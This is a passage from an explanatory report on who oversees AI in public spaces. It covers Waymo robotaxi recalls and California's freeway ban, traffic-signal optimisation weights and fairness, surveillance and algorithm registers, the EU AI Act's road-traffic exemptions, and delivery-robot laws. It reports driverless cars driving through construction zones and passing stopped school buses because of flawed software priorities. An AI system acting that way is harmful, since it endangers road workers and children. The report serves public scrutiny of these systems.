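City and county lawyers will be able to sue when a car blocks an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes, with penalties of up to $10,000 per car that go to the local government. Cities had asked for power over robotaxis for years, and this gives them a little. But half an hour is a long time at a fire, and a 20-minute delay would not qualify under this provision. Cortese's bill originally limited how many cars one remote operator could monitor, but The Legal 500's summary of the final law does not include that limit. Waymo's agents in the Philippines may fall outside the rule on remote drivers, since the company says they advise the cars and do not drive them.

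### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo's freeway service has been the hardest test of these powers. The company began carrying riders on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In six incidents over two days in April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes under construction. Elliot Slade, who rode through a construction zone with his fiancée that month, told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that the car sped up despite the signs and lights, and that he thought they were going to die. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May.

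Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June and filed its first report with NHTSA on 17 June, covering 3,871 cars. In the updated version, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company says the cars could enter a construction zone and drive through it at speed because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failed to recognise the zone, or both.

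The planning weights described earlier control this kind of trade-off. If the software treats a slow lorry ahead as a much greater danger than a row of cones, for example, it may steer through the cones to avoid the lorry, putting the people working behind them at risk. Nobody outside Waymo had approved the software's ranking of hazards, and outsiders learned of it only after the cars had acted on it. The recall report does not name the other hazards or state how strongly the software favoured avoiding them. The update "more appropriately" ranked construction zones above other hazards, but the public does not know how large the change was. Waymo also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, and enabled remote agents to give more help there.

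Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. Riders returned to the freeways from late July, first in Phoenix, according to KJZZ (2026). Waymo said in a statement reported by Gizmodo the service would cover its whole area, "including areas with construction".

The quiet months that followed were weak evidence that the update had worked. The recall report dates the entries to three days in roughly the first six months of freeway service. At that rate, a 100-day gap, about the time from late July to early November, would occur about one time in five even if the update had done nothing. The estimate is rough because the fleet was growing and the report mentions other events without giving dates. Still, it suggests that a regulator should ask to see the cars handle staged lane closures before they return,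 instead of waiting to see whether they enter real ones.

On 5 November three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. An officer swerved in front of the robotaxi to slow it, according to Potter. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported that, according to the DMV, the entries had continued despite restrictions and corrective actions after the May incidents. Waymo suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin the same day, although the order did not apply there. The public learned of the order only on 17 November.

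The ban lasts until Waymo satisfies the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. On 19 November the company filed two more recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo said the next day that it was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other followed a collision at a junction, where a car obeyed a police officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November.

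In WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Koopman called the freeway order "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" and pointed out that it hurts Waymo's airport business, a large part of the value the company hopes to gain. The order therefore gives Waymo a much stronger financial reason to fix the fault than any ticket would.

The fault may still be hard to fix. Andrew Hawkins, transport editor of the technology site The Verge, noted in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that delays in reaching remote staff matter more at freeway speeds. At 70 mph a car covers about 31 metres a second, so it would travel 3 to 9 metres during the average link delays that companies reported to Senator Markey. If the remote agent then takes five seconds to look at the images and answer, the car travels more than 150 metres,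 which could put it well inside a work site.

Waymo can fairly say that the Burlingame entries injured nobody and that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Some trips that it no longer makes by freeway will go to human drivers, who may be more dangerous. But the company's published comparison excludes freeways, so it is not evidence that the cars are safer there. It also does not count road workers separately, though the DMV's order was meant to protect them. These workers gain nothing from the rides, and a good overall safety record would not make it acceptable to drive through their work site at speed.

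### School buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why some Waymos stopped and then drove on. The cars already had features to keep them from obstructing buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do, and the new predictions could cause a car waiting correctly behind a bus to treat itself as an obstruction. It then drove past the bus while the lights were still flashing. By this account, no engineer decided that a bus's progress mattered more than the children getting off it. That priority resulted from the interaction between the new predictions and the existing rule against obstructing buses, so a regulator who had read only the rule would probably have approved it.

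Waymo identified the fault in October and updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It had received 12 tickets linked to the fault, and no car had hit anyone. When Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, its evidence included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, which a careful driver never does.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had meanwhile documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official asked the company whether it had done so. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined its request, the district's police chief said in a report relayed by Wilkins in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*. The district then recorded a 20th violation after the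 date on which Waymo said it had fixed the fault, according to CBS News in *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the violations under review had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no tickets since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If so, the cars' behaviour improved only after months in which the company had described the fault as repaired.

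Austin's experience supports Koopman's point about records. The school district could not order Waymo off the road, and its tickets did not immediately stop the violations, but its dated list of them gave federal investigators specific incidents to ask about. A district without its own police department would have had more trouble compiling that list.

NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a Santa Monica primary school. The Los Angeles Times reported that NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin.

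### Juries and the Teamsters' lawsuit

Courts can impose far larger sums than police can. In 2025 a Florida jury awarded $243 million against Tesla, more than 240 times what Waymo owed in San Francisco parking fines. About $200 million of it was punitive damages, meant to punish a company and deter others. Yet about two months after the verdict, Tesla released its "Mad Max" driving profile. The verdict may have had some effect inside the company, but it evidently did not make Tesla abandon faster and more assertive driving.

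Unlike the Tesla, a robotaxi has no driver to share the blame, so its owner would be more exposed to liability. California's notices could help injured people bring such cases, because they document violations that police previously had no standard way to record. Jurors, who are members of the public, can condemn a design in a way that frightens its maker, but they cannot set the speed or following distance that the next version must use.

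The Teamsters have gone to court to challenge the rules themselves, while every other measure described here punishes or corrects a breach. In August 2026 the union's California branch announced that it was suing the DMV over rules that let companies seek permits to test and deploy driverless heavy lorries, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026). The rules ended a ban on driverless vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds, and belong to the same package that created the notices of noncompliance. But a court normally decides whether an agency acted lawfully, and leaves the agency to decide whether driverless lorries are a good idea. If the union won, the question would probably return to the DMV, with the union in a stronger position to bargain.

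### Which measures worked, and how quickly

| Measure | Time taken | Result so far | Who chose the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own freeway pause, May 2026 | 1 day after the Bay Area entries | Riders off freeways for about 10 weeks | Waymo |
| Freeway recall, June 2026 | 29 days from the Bay Area entries to the first updates | New entries in November | Waymo |
| School-bus recall, 2025 | 44 days from the first known case to the first updates | More violations, then no tickets after March 2026, by Waymo's account | Waymo |
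| California freeway order, November 2026 | 6 days after the Burlingame entries | Driverless rides off freeways nationwide | DMV, which must accept Waymo's fix |
| Florida verdict against Tesla | 6 years | No clear change | Nobody |
| Senate Bill 1246 | 21 months from signature to taking effect | Mostly not yet in force | Legislature |

Waymo's own pause was the quickest response, and the company deserves credit for it. But Waymo also decided when to end the pause, and its cars were back in a closed work zone within four months. Under a recall, too, the company diagnoses the fault, writes the remedy and resumes service, though the regulator may later investigate whether the remedy failed. The state DMV's November order came nearly as fast as Waymo's pause, and it keeps the cars off the freeway until the company has produced evidence that satisfies an official. The order therefore protects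 road workers even if Waymo's next update is no better than the last.

A state can issue an order like this only if it requires a permit in the first place. NHTSA can investigate and press for recalls across the country, but Waymo left freeways in Arizona, Florida and Texas voluntarily, and it could return to them before California is satisfied. A state that has given up most of its authority over driverless cars would find it harder to keep them off its freeways.

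None of the faster measures gave the public a say in the priorities that replaced the faulty ones. Waymo's engineers decided how construction zones should rank against other hazards, and DMV officials will decide whether the result is good enough. The construction crews who would be hit if both were wrong have no formal part in that review. Legislators did change the rules after years of complaints from San Francisco's firefighters, but the changes covered phone lines, technicians and penalties, and left the software's priorities to the companies.

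The DMV could open its review to the public without weakening the order. It could publish the tests that Waymo's cars must pass, with the results, and invite comments from road crews and the Highway Patrol before it lets the cars back. Waymo would object to the delay, and some published details might help a rival or a vandal. But the ban protects the workers during the review, so a comment period of a few weeks would cost the company some revenue without putting anyone on the road in more danger from its cars.

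## Who oversees the AI that runs traffic lights and road networks?

A city owns its traffic lights, so it can change how they behave without a recall or a court order. The council can tell its engineers to give buses more green time or to shorten the wait at a crossing outside a school. But traffic engineers, the writers of national manuals and software suppliers choose most of the numbers that produce those results, and councillors rarely debate them.

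### From fixed plans to software that learns

Many junctions still run on a fixed plan. Engineers count the traffic and then calculate the cycle, which is the time the lights take to serve every direction once. In 1958 Frederick Webster of Britain's Road Research Laboratory published a formula for this that engineers still use:

cycle length = (1.5 × L + 5) ÷ (1 − Y)

L is the number of seconds in each cycle when nobody moves, for instance while the lights change. Y measures how busy the junction is. Engineers divide the traffic arriving on each road by the most that road could carry if its light never turned red, then add the results for all the roads. If the main road gets 900 vehicles an hour out of a possible 1,800 and the side road gets 360 out of 1,800, Y is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. With 10 lost seconds, the cycle lasts 20 ÷ 0.3, or about 67 seconds. The main road gets about 40 seconds of green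 and the side road about 16.

Webster's formula gives the traffic-signal cycle with roughly the lowest average delay to vehicles, but it doesn't include pedestrians. People usually cross the main road while the side road has a green light, so anyone who just misses that light waits about 50 seconds, however many others are waiting.

Adaptive signal control sets traffic lights using live measurements instead of old traffic counts. London's SCOOT system moves each light change by a few seconds. It also adjusts the length of the cycle and the interval between one junction's green and the next, so that a group of vehicles can pass several junctions without stopping. SCATS, which road engineers in Sydney developed in the 1970s, measures how fully traffic used the last green in each direction and shifts green time to the busiest directions. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026)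 notes that systems like SCATS mainly serve vehicles and often need additions to accommodate pedestrians or cyclists.

Surtrac, developed at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, plans signals separately at each junction. The software predicts when groups of vehicles will arrive, works out the sequence of green lights that would clear them with the least delay, and sends a forecast of departing traffic to the neighbouring junctions. In a 2012 trial at nine junctions, its developers found that vehicles' journey times fell by about 25 per cent and their waiting times by about 40 per cent. Chinese "city brain" systems combine signals, cameras and other city data on one platform. Alibaba, which began building the first in Hangzhou in 2016, reported that vehicles in one district moved 15 per cent faster.

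Newer systems learn their timings. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different timings on a simulated street network, receives a score for each result and gradually shifts toward timings that score well. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* cites several studies in which reinforcement learning managed traffic better than conventional methods. If the score, called the objective function, measures only vehicle delay, the program will learn to keep pedestrians waiting whenever that shortens the delay.

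Google's Green Light uses driving patterns from Google Maps to model a junction and recommends changes to the existing signal plan, which city engineers can accept or reject. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) reported that Green Light covered 114 junctions in Boston and ran in 18 cities. About 20 cities were taking part when Vancouver joined in July 2026, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026).

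Google Research's *Green Light* mentions a "potential for up to 30% reduction in stops", and the company says emissions could fall by up to 10 per cent. These are best cases, so an ordinary junction will gain less. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* found that traffic on some Seattle streets was running "a little more smoothly" after a test at five junctions. Neither of Google's figures covers the time pedestrians or bus passengers spend waiting.

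An engineer must accept each recommendation, so residents have an official to question. Google says engineers can make a change in as little as five minutes, which may be enough time to enter new timings but is hardly enough to find out who will wait longer because of them.

### One bus or ten cars

Suppose the light is green for a main road and ten more cars, carrying 13 people, are approaching. Six pedestrians and a bus with 40 people aboard are waiting to cross. The software can hold the green for another 10 seconds, which makes the bus and pedestrians wait that much longer, or end it now, which stops the cars for 30 seconds.

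| What the software counts | Cost of extending the green | Cost of ending it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 1 × 10 = 10 | 10 × 30 = 300 | Extend |
| People | 46 × 10 = 460 | 13 × 30 = 390 | End |
| People, plus 10 for each car that must stop | 460 | 390 + 100 = 490 | Extend |
| People, with only 20 aboard the bus | 26 × 10 = 260 | 390 | Extend |

The software extends the green if it counts vehicles but ends it if it counts people. The third row adds a penalty for stops, which engineers often include because a car burns more fuel when it stops and restarts. Any penalty above 7 person-seconds per car would switch the decision back to extending the green. A council could therefore announce that its signals treat everyone equally even though a small figure elsewhere in the formula favours drivers.

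The last row shows that counting people does not always favour the bus, which would need more than 33 people aboard to get priority. Most signal systems cannot detect how full a bus is, so engineers must assume a typical load. If they assume 40 all day, nearly empty buses late in the evening will hold up cars that together carry more people.

### Fairness in signal control

A system that minimises total delay can treat a few people very badly. Suppose one car is waiting on a side street and the next gap in the main-road traffic is 140 seconds away. Letting the car out sooner would stop ten other cars for 15 seconds each, adding 150 vehicle-seconds of delay. Waiting for the gap adds only 140, so the software makes the car wait. If the city ruled that nobody may wait longer than 90 seconds, the car would get out 50 seconds earlier, but total delay would rise from 140 to 240 vehicle-seconds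 (90 for the waiting car and 150 for the others).

*FairSCOSCA* (2026) calls fairness a significant but largely overlooked part of traffic control, and its survey of earlier work shows that researchers have defined it in different ways. Some tried to keep queues equal. Others limited the longest delay for any vehicle or added an "equity factor" to the score a program learns from. One team distinguished fairness between individual vehicles from fairness between streams, meaning all the traffic going in one direction. These definitions can conflict. Equalizing queues counts a full bus as one vehicle, and limiting vehicle delay does not help pedestrians.

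*FairSCOSCA* adds fairness to signal systems like SCOOT and SCATS. Many cities already own such systems, and changing their priorities could be cheaper than replacing them. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* instead trains a new controller from scratch to coordinate signals for pedestrians as well as vehicles. *Fair and Safe* (2025) proposes a real-time controller meant to achieve both fairness and safety. Researchers can calculate how much delay each version of fairness adds, but a city still has to decide which version it wants and how much extra delay it will accept.

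### Who chooses the weights

A city's traffic engineers usually choose the final settings, as a carmaker's engineers do for driving software, but they work within limits set by others. National manuals supply many of the numbers. British guidance long assumed that pedestrians cross at 1.2 metres per second, which allows 10 seconds for a 12-metre road. Someone who walks at 0.8 metres per second needs 15 seconds. This technical assumption determines who can cross without hurrying. Researchers at University College London found in 2012 that most people aged 65 and over in England walked more slowly than the guidance assumed.

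Suppliers decide which choices a city has. If their software has no setting for pedestrian delay, engineers cannot give it a weight. An ordinary push-button shows that somebody is waiting but not how many people, so the city needs cameras or other sensors to count them. In 2014 Transport for London began trials of a version of SCOOT that used cameras to count waiting pedestrians and lengthen their green when a crowd had formed. Treating pedestrians fairly may therefore require monitoring them more closely, and the city would need rules for that monitoring.

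Elected politicians can overrule these defaults by adopting a clear policy. Copenhagen timed the lights on Nørrebrogade, a busy cycling street, so that people riding at 20 kilometres per hour could catch one green after another. Drivers had to adapt to the cyclists' speed. A bus-priority policy involves similar decisions, such as whether all buses or only late ones get extra green time, and how many seconds they get. If the council leaves these decisions open, its engineers will in effect decide how much priority buses get.

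### The contract

Residents have the best chance to influence a signal system when the city buys it. The contract settles which data the supplier collects, whether city staff can change the weights themselves, and whether they may publish them. The city can choose a different supplier before it signs, but afterwards it may have to pay for each change or wait until the contract ends. A council that approves the purchase as routine equipment spending may not realise that it is also deciding, for years to come, who will wait at the lights.

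Councils usually oversee traffic technology by voting on spending, so a tool that a company supplies free of charge may never come before them. Vancouver can leave Green Light at any time with 60 days' notice, but residents can press for withdrawal only if they know how its recommendations have affected them.

### San Diego's streetlights

Most San Diego residents did not know that the city's new streetlights had cameras. The city began installing them in 2016, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023). It bought more than 3,000 of the streetlights as a sustainability upgrade, and their sensors were also meant to count traffic and parked cars. When residents found out about the cameras, there was a public furor, according to the San Diego Reader, and the city switched the cameras off in 2020.

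The council then spent about two years on an ordinance to regulate how the city acquires, uses and pays for surveillance technology. Late objections from the police delayed it, but the council adopted it in 2022. City departments now need the council's approval for how they use such technology, and a Privacy Advisory Board reviews it.

The first technology to go through the new process was a police version of the streetlights. In August 2023 the council allowed cameras and automatic number-plate readers on 500 of them. In October a council committee advanced a five-year contract with Ubicquia (City of San Diego, 2023), with Flock Safety supplying the plate readers. The council gave final approval on 14 November, after nearly eight months of discussion (San Diego Police Department, *San Diego Police Get Final Approval to Deploy Smart Streetlight*, 2023). Under the ordinance the city still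 got the cameras, but this time the police had to say what they were for before the purchase, and councillors had to vote in public.

On 9 December 2025 the council reviewed 54 police technologies in one meeting, with nearly six hours of comment and debate. KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025) reported that the council approved 52 of them unanimously. The streetlights passed 6 to 2 and the plate readers 5 to 3, according to 10News. Hundreds of residents spoke, most against the plate readers. Times of San Diego (2025) lists Sean Elo-Rivera, who also leads the council's campaign for local control of robotaxis, among the opponents.

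Six hours divided equally would have allowed less than seven minutes for each technology. In April 2026 the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board voted to report on the plate readers separately from the other 53 technologies, according to its *Minutes of Special Meeting* (2026). Separate reports should make it harder for one controversial system to crowd out scrutiny of the rest.

The argument returned during the June 2026 budget debate, when the council discussed whether to fund libraries or license plate readers. Elo-Rivera and Vivian Moreno worried about collecting private information while federal immigration enforcement in the city grew. Raul Campillo replied that the readers had caught killers in his district and called the comparison with library funding false. Marni von Wilpert warned that defunding the contract would have consequences. KPBS's *Some library hours restored in San Diego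 budget* (2026) reported that the council left the contract in place.

Other California cities have made different decisions about the same technology. Mountain View ended its contract with Flock, and in March 2026 San Jose's council voted unanimously to keep its readers but scale back parts of the programme, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026). Each council could decide for itself because it controlled its own contract, but California's cities have no such power over robotaxis.

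San Diego's ordinance covers surveillance technology and protects people from being watched without a public decision. Signal software that records nobody but always favours drivers could fall outside it, so the ordinance would not necessarily help someone who waits too long to cross the road.

### Algorithm registers

A register lists the algorithms that a public body uses, so that residents can look them up. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020. Their entries explain in plain language what a system does, which data it uses and how staff supervise it. Britain's equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common form that officials fill in and publish. The government introduced it in 2021 and made it compulsory for central departments in 2024. Local authorities, which run most of the country's traffic signals, do not have to use it.

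A register can reveal a system like San Diego's before a journalist does, provided that officials enter it honestly, but it is less useful for finding out how a system treats people. "This software improves traffic flow" would be a truthful entry for any row of the bus table. To show which row applied, officials would need to record whether the software counts vehicles or people, what penalty it puts on stops, and how long a pedestrian may have to wait. Engineers already have this information, and a resident could check the pedestrian wait by timing it.

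Registers also impose no consequences. In Bovens's terms, they inform a forum but do not create one, so a resident who dislikes an entry still has to persuade a councillor to act.

### How the EU AI Act treats traffic lights

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest general requirements for "high-risk" systems, and its list of high-risk uses includes "safety components" in the management and operation of road traffic. Cars fall almost entirely outside these requirements. The Act leaves a car's AI to vehicle-approval law and requires the EU only to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

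The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives as examples of high-risk AI a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly, and a control system that gives some road users priority over others. A platform that analyses traffic without directly changing anything is not high-risk. Green Light would probably fall outside the category because an engineer has to apply its advice. But if the engineer accepts every recommendation, the effect on traffic is much the same as if the system acted by itself.

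Even software that controls the lights directly is high-risk only if the road authority or operator using it is a "critical entity", an organisation that a national government has identified as providing an essential service. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls this a "narrow gateway". Two neighbouring cities could run identical software, and the Act's high-risk rules might apply in only one.

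In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software used only for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. According to Recital 7 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the supplier determines a system's intended purpose.

A supplier could therefore argue that its signal software only reduces delay. Signal equipment normally has a separate safeguard that prevents conflicting directions from getting a green light at the same time, even if the software malfunctions, and under the draft guidelines assessors should take such backups into account. The Commission can answer, with good reason, that faulty signal software can cause gridlock and block ambulances. But its examples are only a draft, published in May before the amendment.

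### Three exemptions and the security argument

Road-traffic systems that count as high-risk are exempt from three of the AI Act's main protections for the public. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change to the text, shows that the amendment left all three exemptions in place.

| Article | Rule for most listed high-risk systems that public bodies use | Rule for road-traffic systems |
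|---|---|---|
| 27 | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use | Exempt |
| 49 | Register in an EU database, most of it public | Register nationally |
| 86 | Explain a decision to anyone it seriously affects | Exempt |
| 26 | Assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep logs for at least six months | Same |
| 85 | Anyone can complain to the supervising authority | Same |

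The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It appeared in the EU's official journal nine days before the original date. Systems already in use before December 2027 need to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Because cities run most traffic signals, many residents may have to wait until 2030 for even the basic requirements to apply.

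Legislators wrote in the Act's explanatory notes that critical-infrastructure systems "should only be registered at national level" but gave no reason (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 131*). The usual explanation is security, because a public list of the software running each city's signals would help saboteurs. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission notes that a critical entity can demand compliant software from a supplier without revealing that it is one. According to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, operators of road-traffic systems register with their national authorities, but the Act does not require those national registers to be public.

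Security is a good reason to hide the software's version, its location and its known weaknesses, but a much weaker reason for the other exemptions. Under Article 27, a public body sends the results of its rights assessment to the supervising authority and need not publish them, so an assessment of traffic signals could have stayed confidential. Article 86 covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and a red light would rarely qualify, so that exemption makes little difference to pedestrians. The missing assessment matters more, because it would have required the city to identify the groups its signals were likely to affect and the harm they might suffer.

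A supplier that decides its listed system poses no significant risk must still enter it in the EU database, under a separate paragraph of Article 49 that makes no exception for road traffic. Read literally, the Act could make a low-risk traffic system easier for the public to find than a high-risk one.

Residents still have the right to complain, but they may not be able to find out whether their local road authority is a critical entity, and so whether the high-risk rules apply to their traffic lights. National governments could partly solve this by publishing their registers without the sensitive details. Meanwhile, nothing in the exemptions prevents a council from publishing the weights its traffic system uses and its longest pedestrian waits. Disclosing that a city counts bus passengers, for example, would not help anyone break into its signals.

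## Who oversees robot assistants in public places?

Unlike traffic lights, delivery robots belong to private companies, and often no public body has decided how they should behave around people. Other robots patrol car parks, scrub supermarket floors and keep care-home residents company. Most of the rules that apply to them cover how manufacturers build them, not how they behave around bystanders.

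### The robots in service

Delivery robots are the most visible robot assistants in public places. Serve Robotics expanded to 20 US cities in 2025 and works with 3,500 restaurants, according to Global News' *Delivery robots could be coming back to Vancouver's streets* (2026). Its rival Coco runs 50 to 100 robots in Santa Monica, California. DoorDash's Dot is much larger and weighs 350 pounds. It carries up to 30 pounds of groceries and can travel at 20 mph, mainly in bicycle lanes. In Britain, trials have spread to London, Stockton-on-Tees and Nottingham, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026).

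Cleaning robots work in shops and airports, and guide robots lead visitors through some large buildings. Some care homes use PARO, a robotic seal that moves and makes sounds when people stroke it. Humanoid robots work mainly in factories. Apollo 2, a humanoid running Google DeepMind's software, sorted parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany with 96 per cent success, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026).

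Humanoid robots have also begun to enter homes. In October 2025, 1X started taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot. When NEO cannot do a chore, the owner can let a company employee operate it remotely, using its cameras. The owner agrees to this, but a visiting friend or a cleaner may not know that a stranger is watching.

### Product law and standards

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers many of these robots. Makers must assess the risks of contact between people and machines, including the psychological stress of working beside one. If a machine relies on machine-learned software that can change itself for a safety function, an outside body must check it before sale. Makers must also ensure that the versions of safety software a machine has run can be traced for five years after each upload. National authorities can ask for those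 records, but the public has no right to them. The regulation governs whether a company may sell a robot, but not whether the robot belongs on a particular pavement or in a particular lounge.

Voluntary standards cover the engineering detail. ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization, has covered personal-care robots since 2014, including servant robots and machines that help people move. Walking robots need a different approach because an emergency stop can cut the power to a wheeled robot, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on the person who pressed the button. A committee has been drafting ISO 25785-1 for robots that must balance actively, but it would apply only to industrial use.

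A separate series of standards, ISO 4448, covers robots in pedestrian spaces. Tiny Mile, a delivery-robot company, told Toronto's council in 2021 that the Urban Robotics Foundation was developing it with municipal, accessibility and robotics experts. Such experts can write a good standard, but voters cannot remove them, and the standard binds no one until a council adopts it.

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek recalls of products sold to consumers. Companies must normally report a potentially dangerous defect to the commission within 24 hours of learning of it. A humanoid robot sold for home use would fall under its authority, but a delivery robot that a company owns and operates may not. Delivery robots fall outside motor-vehicle codes, which leaves their oversight to the states, according to the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center's *Personal Delivery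 Devices (PDDs) Legislative Tracker (Version 1.0)* (2021). When a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian, the collision must appear in a federal crash report, but when a delivery robot does, there may be no public record unless a state law or city permit requires one.

### State laws on delivery robots

At least 23 states had laws on delivery robots, or "personal delivery devices", by the end of 2022, according to Supply Chain Dive. Virginia passed the first in 2017 and Idaho the second, and lawmakers in both states drafted them with the robot maker Starship Technologies, according to Route Fifty's *Food Delivery Robots Gaining Popularity* (2021). In 2020 Virginia raised its weight limit from 50 to 500 pounds. A robot maker can tell legislators what its machines can do, but it has a commercial interest in the limits, and no comparable organisation represented pedestrians in the drafting.

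The West Virginia Legislature's *Rules for personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* are typical in giving the robot "all the rights and duties applicable to a pedestrian". The robot must yield to people on foot, carry an identification number and have an operator who monitors or controls it. It may travel on a pavement at up to 12 mph, about four times walking pace. The operator needs only $100,000 of liability insurance to cover all its robots together. Cities may not make rules inconsistent with the statute, including limits on the hours or zones in which robots operate. Missouri's statute, in a copy published by Counsel Stack, lets robots use any pavement in any municipality at up to 10 mph. Oklahoma's has similar terms, according to Pocket Law's *Personal delivery device*.

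These limits determine how much harm a collision could do. A moving object's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed:

| Rule | Weight and speed allowed | Energy at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire law | 80 lb at 10 mph | about 360 joules |
| Georgia law | 500 lb at 4 mph | about 360 joules |
| Georgia bill, 2026 | 500 lb at 7 mph | about 1,110 joules |
| DoorDash's proposal for New Mexico | 500 lb at 10 mph near pedestrians | about 2,270 joules |

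The first two laws look very different but allow the same kinetic energy, about five times that of an adult walking. The heavier robot would push a person harder because it has 2.5 times the momentum. In January 2026, State Representative Todd Jones presented the Georgia bill as a safety measure that would cap speeds at 7 mph and require a constant audible signal, according to WSB-TV's *New bill may put regulations on food delivery robots in Atlanta* (2026). If the older 4 mph limit was still in force and the weight limit stayed the same, the 7 mph cap would triple the energy allowed, which few voters would notice from the announcement.

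DoorDash told New Mexico legislators in July 2026 that it did not strictly need a state law to operate but wanted one. Its proposal would require insurance and bar local governments from adding taxes, fees or rules, except for public safety. KANW's *Delivery company DoorDash wants to roll out robots on New Mexico roads* (2026) reports that State Senator Linda Trujillo called the ban on local rules a "huge red flag". Kierra Phifer of DoorDash replied that the company did not want to sidestep local governments. By contrast, Tennessee's 2026 law authorises the robots but lets local governments ban them.

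### Chicago's pilot

Chicago kept control of its pavements. Its council approved a pilot of delivery robots in 2022, and the city licensed Coco in November 2024. Serve began operating in September 2025, according to CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*. The city wanted to find out whether the robots could replace vehicle trips without inconveniencing other people on the pavement.

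Josh Robertson, a resident, started a petition to pause Chicago's delivery robot pilot after the robots' lights and cameras made his family step aside. When the companies asked to operate throughout the 1st Ward, its alderman, Daniel La Spata, surveyed residents. More than 750 people replied, and nearly 84 per cent strongly disagreed with sharing the pavements with the robots, according to CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed*. La Spata blocked the expansion but let Coco, one of the companies, keep its existing area.

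The survey was open to anyone who cared enough to answer, in a Chicago ward of about 54,000 people, so it is weak evidence of what most residents thought. The alderman still used the answers when making a decision. A Serve executive objected that robot delivery is an option for the customer and "not a mandate", according to Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*. But staff at one restaurant told CBS News that the delivery services choose between a robot and a human courier, and people walking past have no choice.

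In late March 2026 a Serve robot drove through a glass bus shelter, and a Coco robot hit another shelter. Both companies paid for the repairs, according to IBTimes Singapore's *Counting the Collisions*. By June the petition had about 4,400 signatures and the robots had lost access to two small areas, according to MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*. In September residents complained of traffic jams on the pavement when a video of clustered Coco robots spread online (CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral*).

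The strongest protection for Chicago's residents is the pilot's end date. The robots must stop in May 2027 unless the council acts, so the companies, not the petitioners, need to win a majority. The council could make a better decision by first requiring figures on collisions, blocked pavements and car trips replaced. Some residents who dislike the robots may still want to keep them if they have replaced many car trips.

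### Other cities

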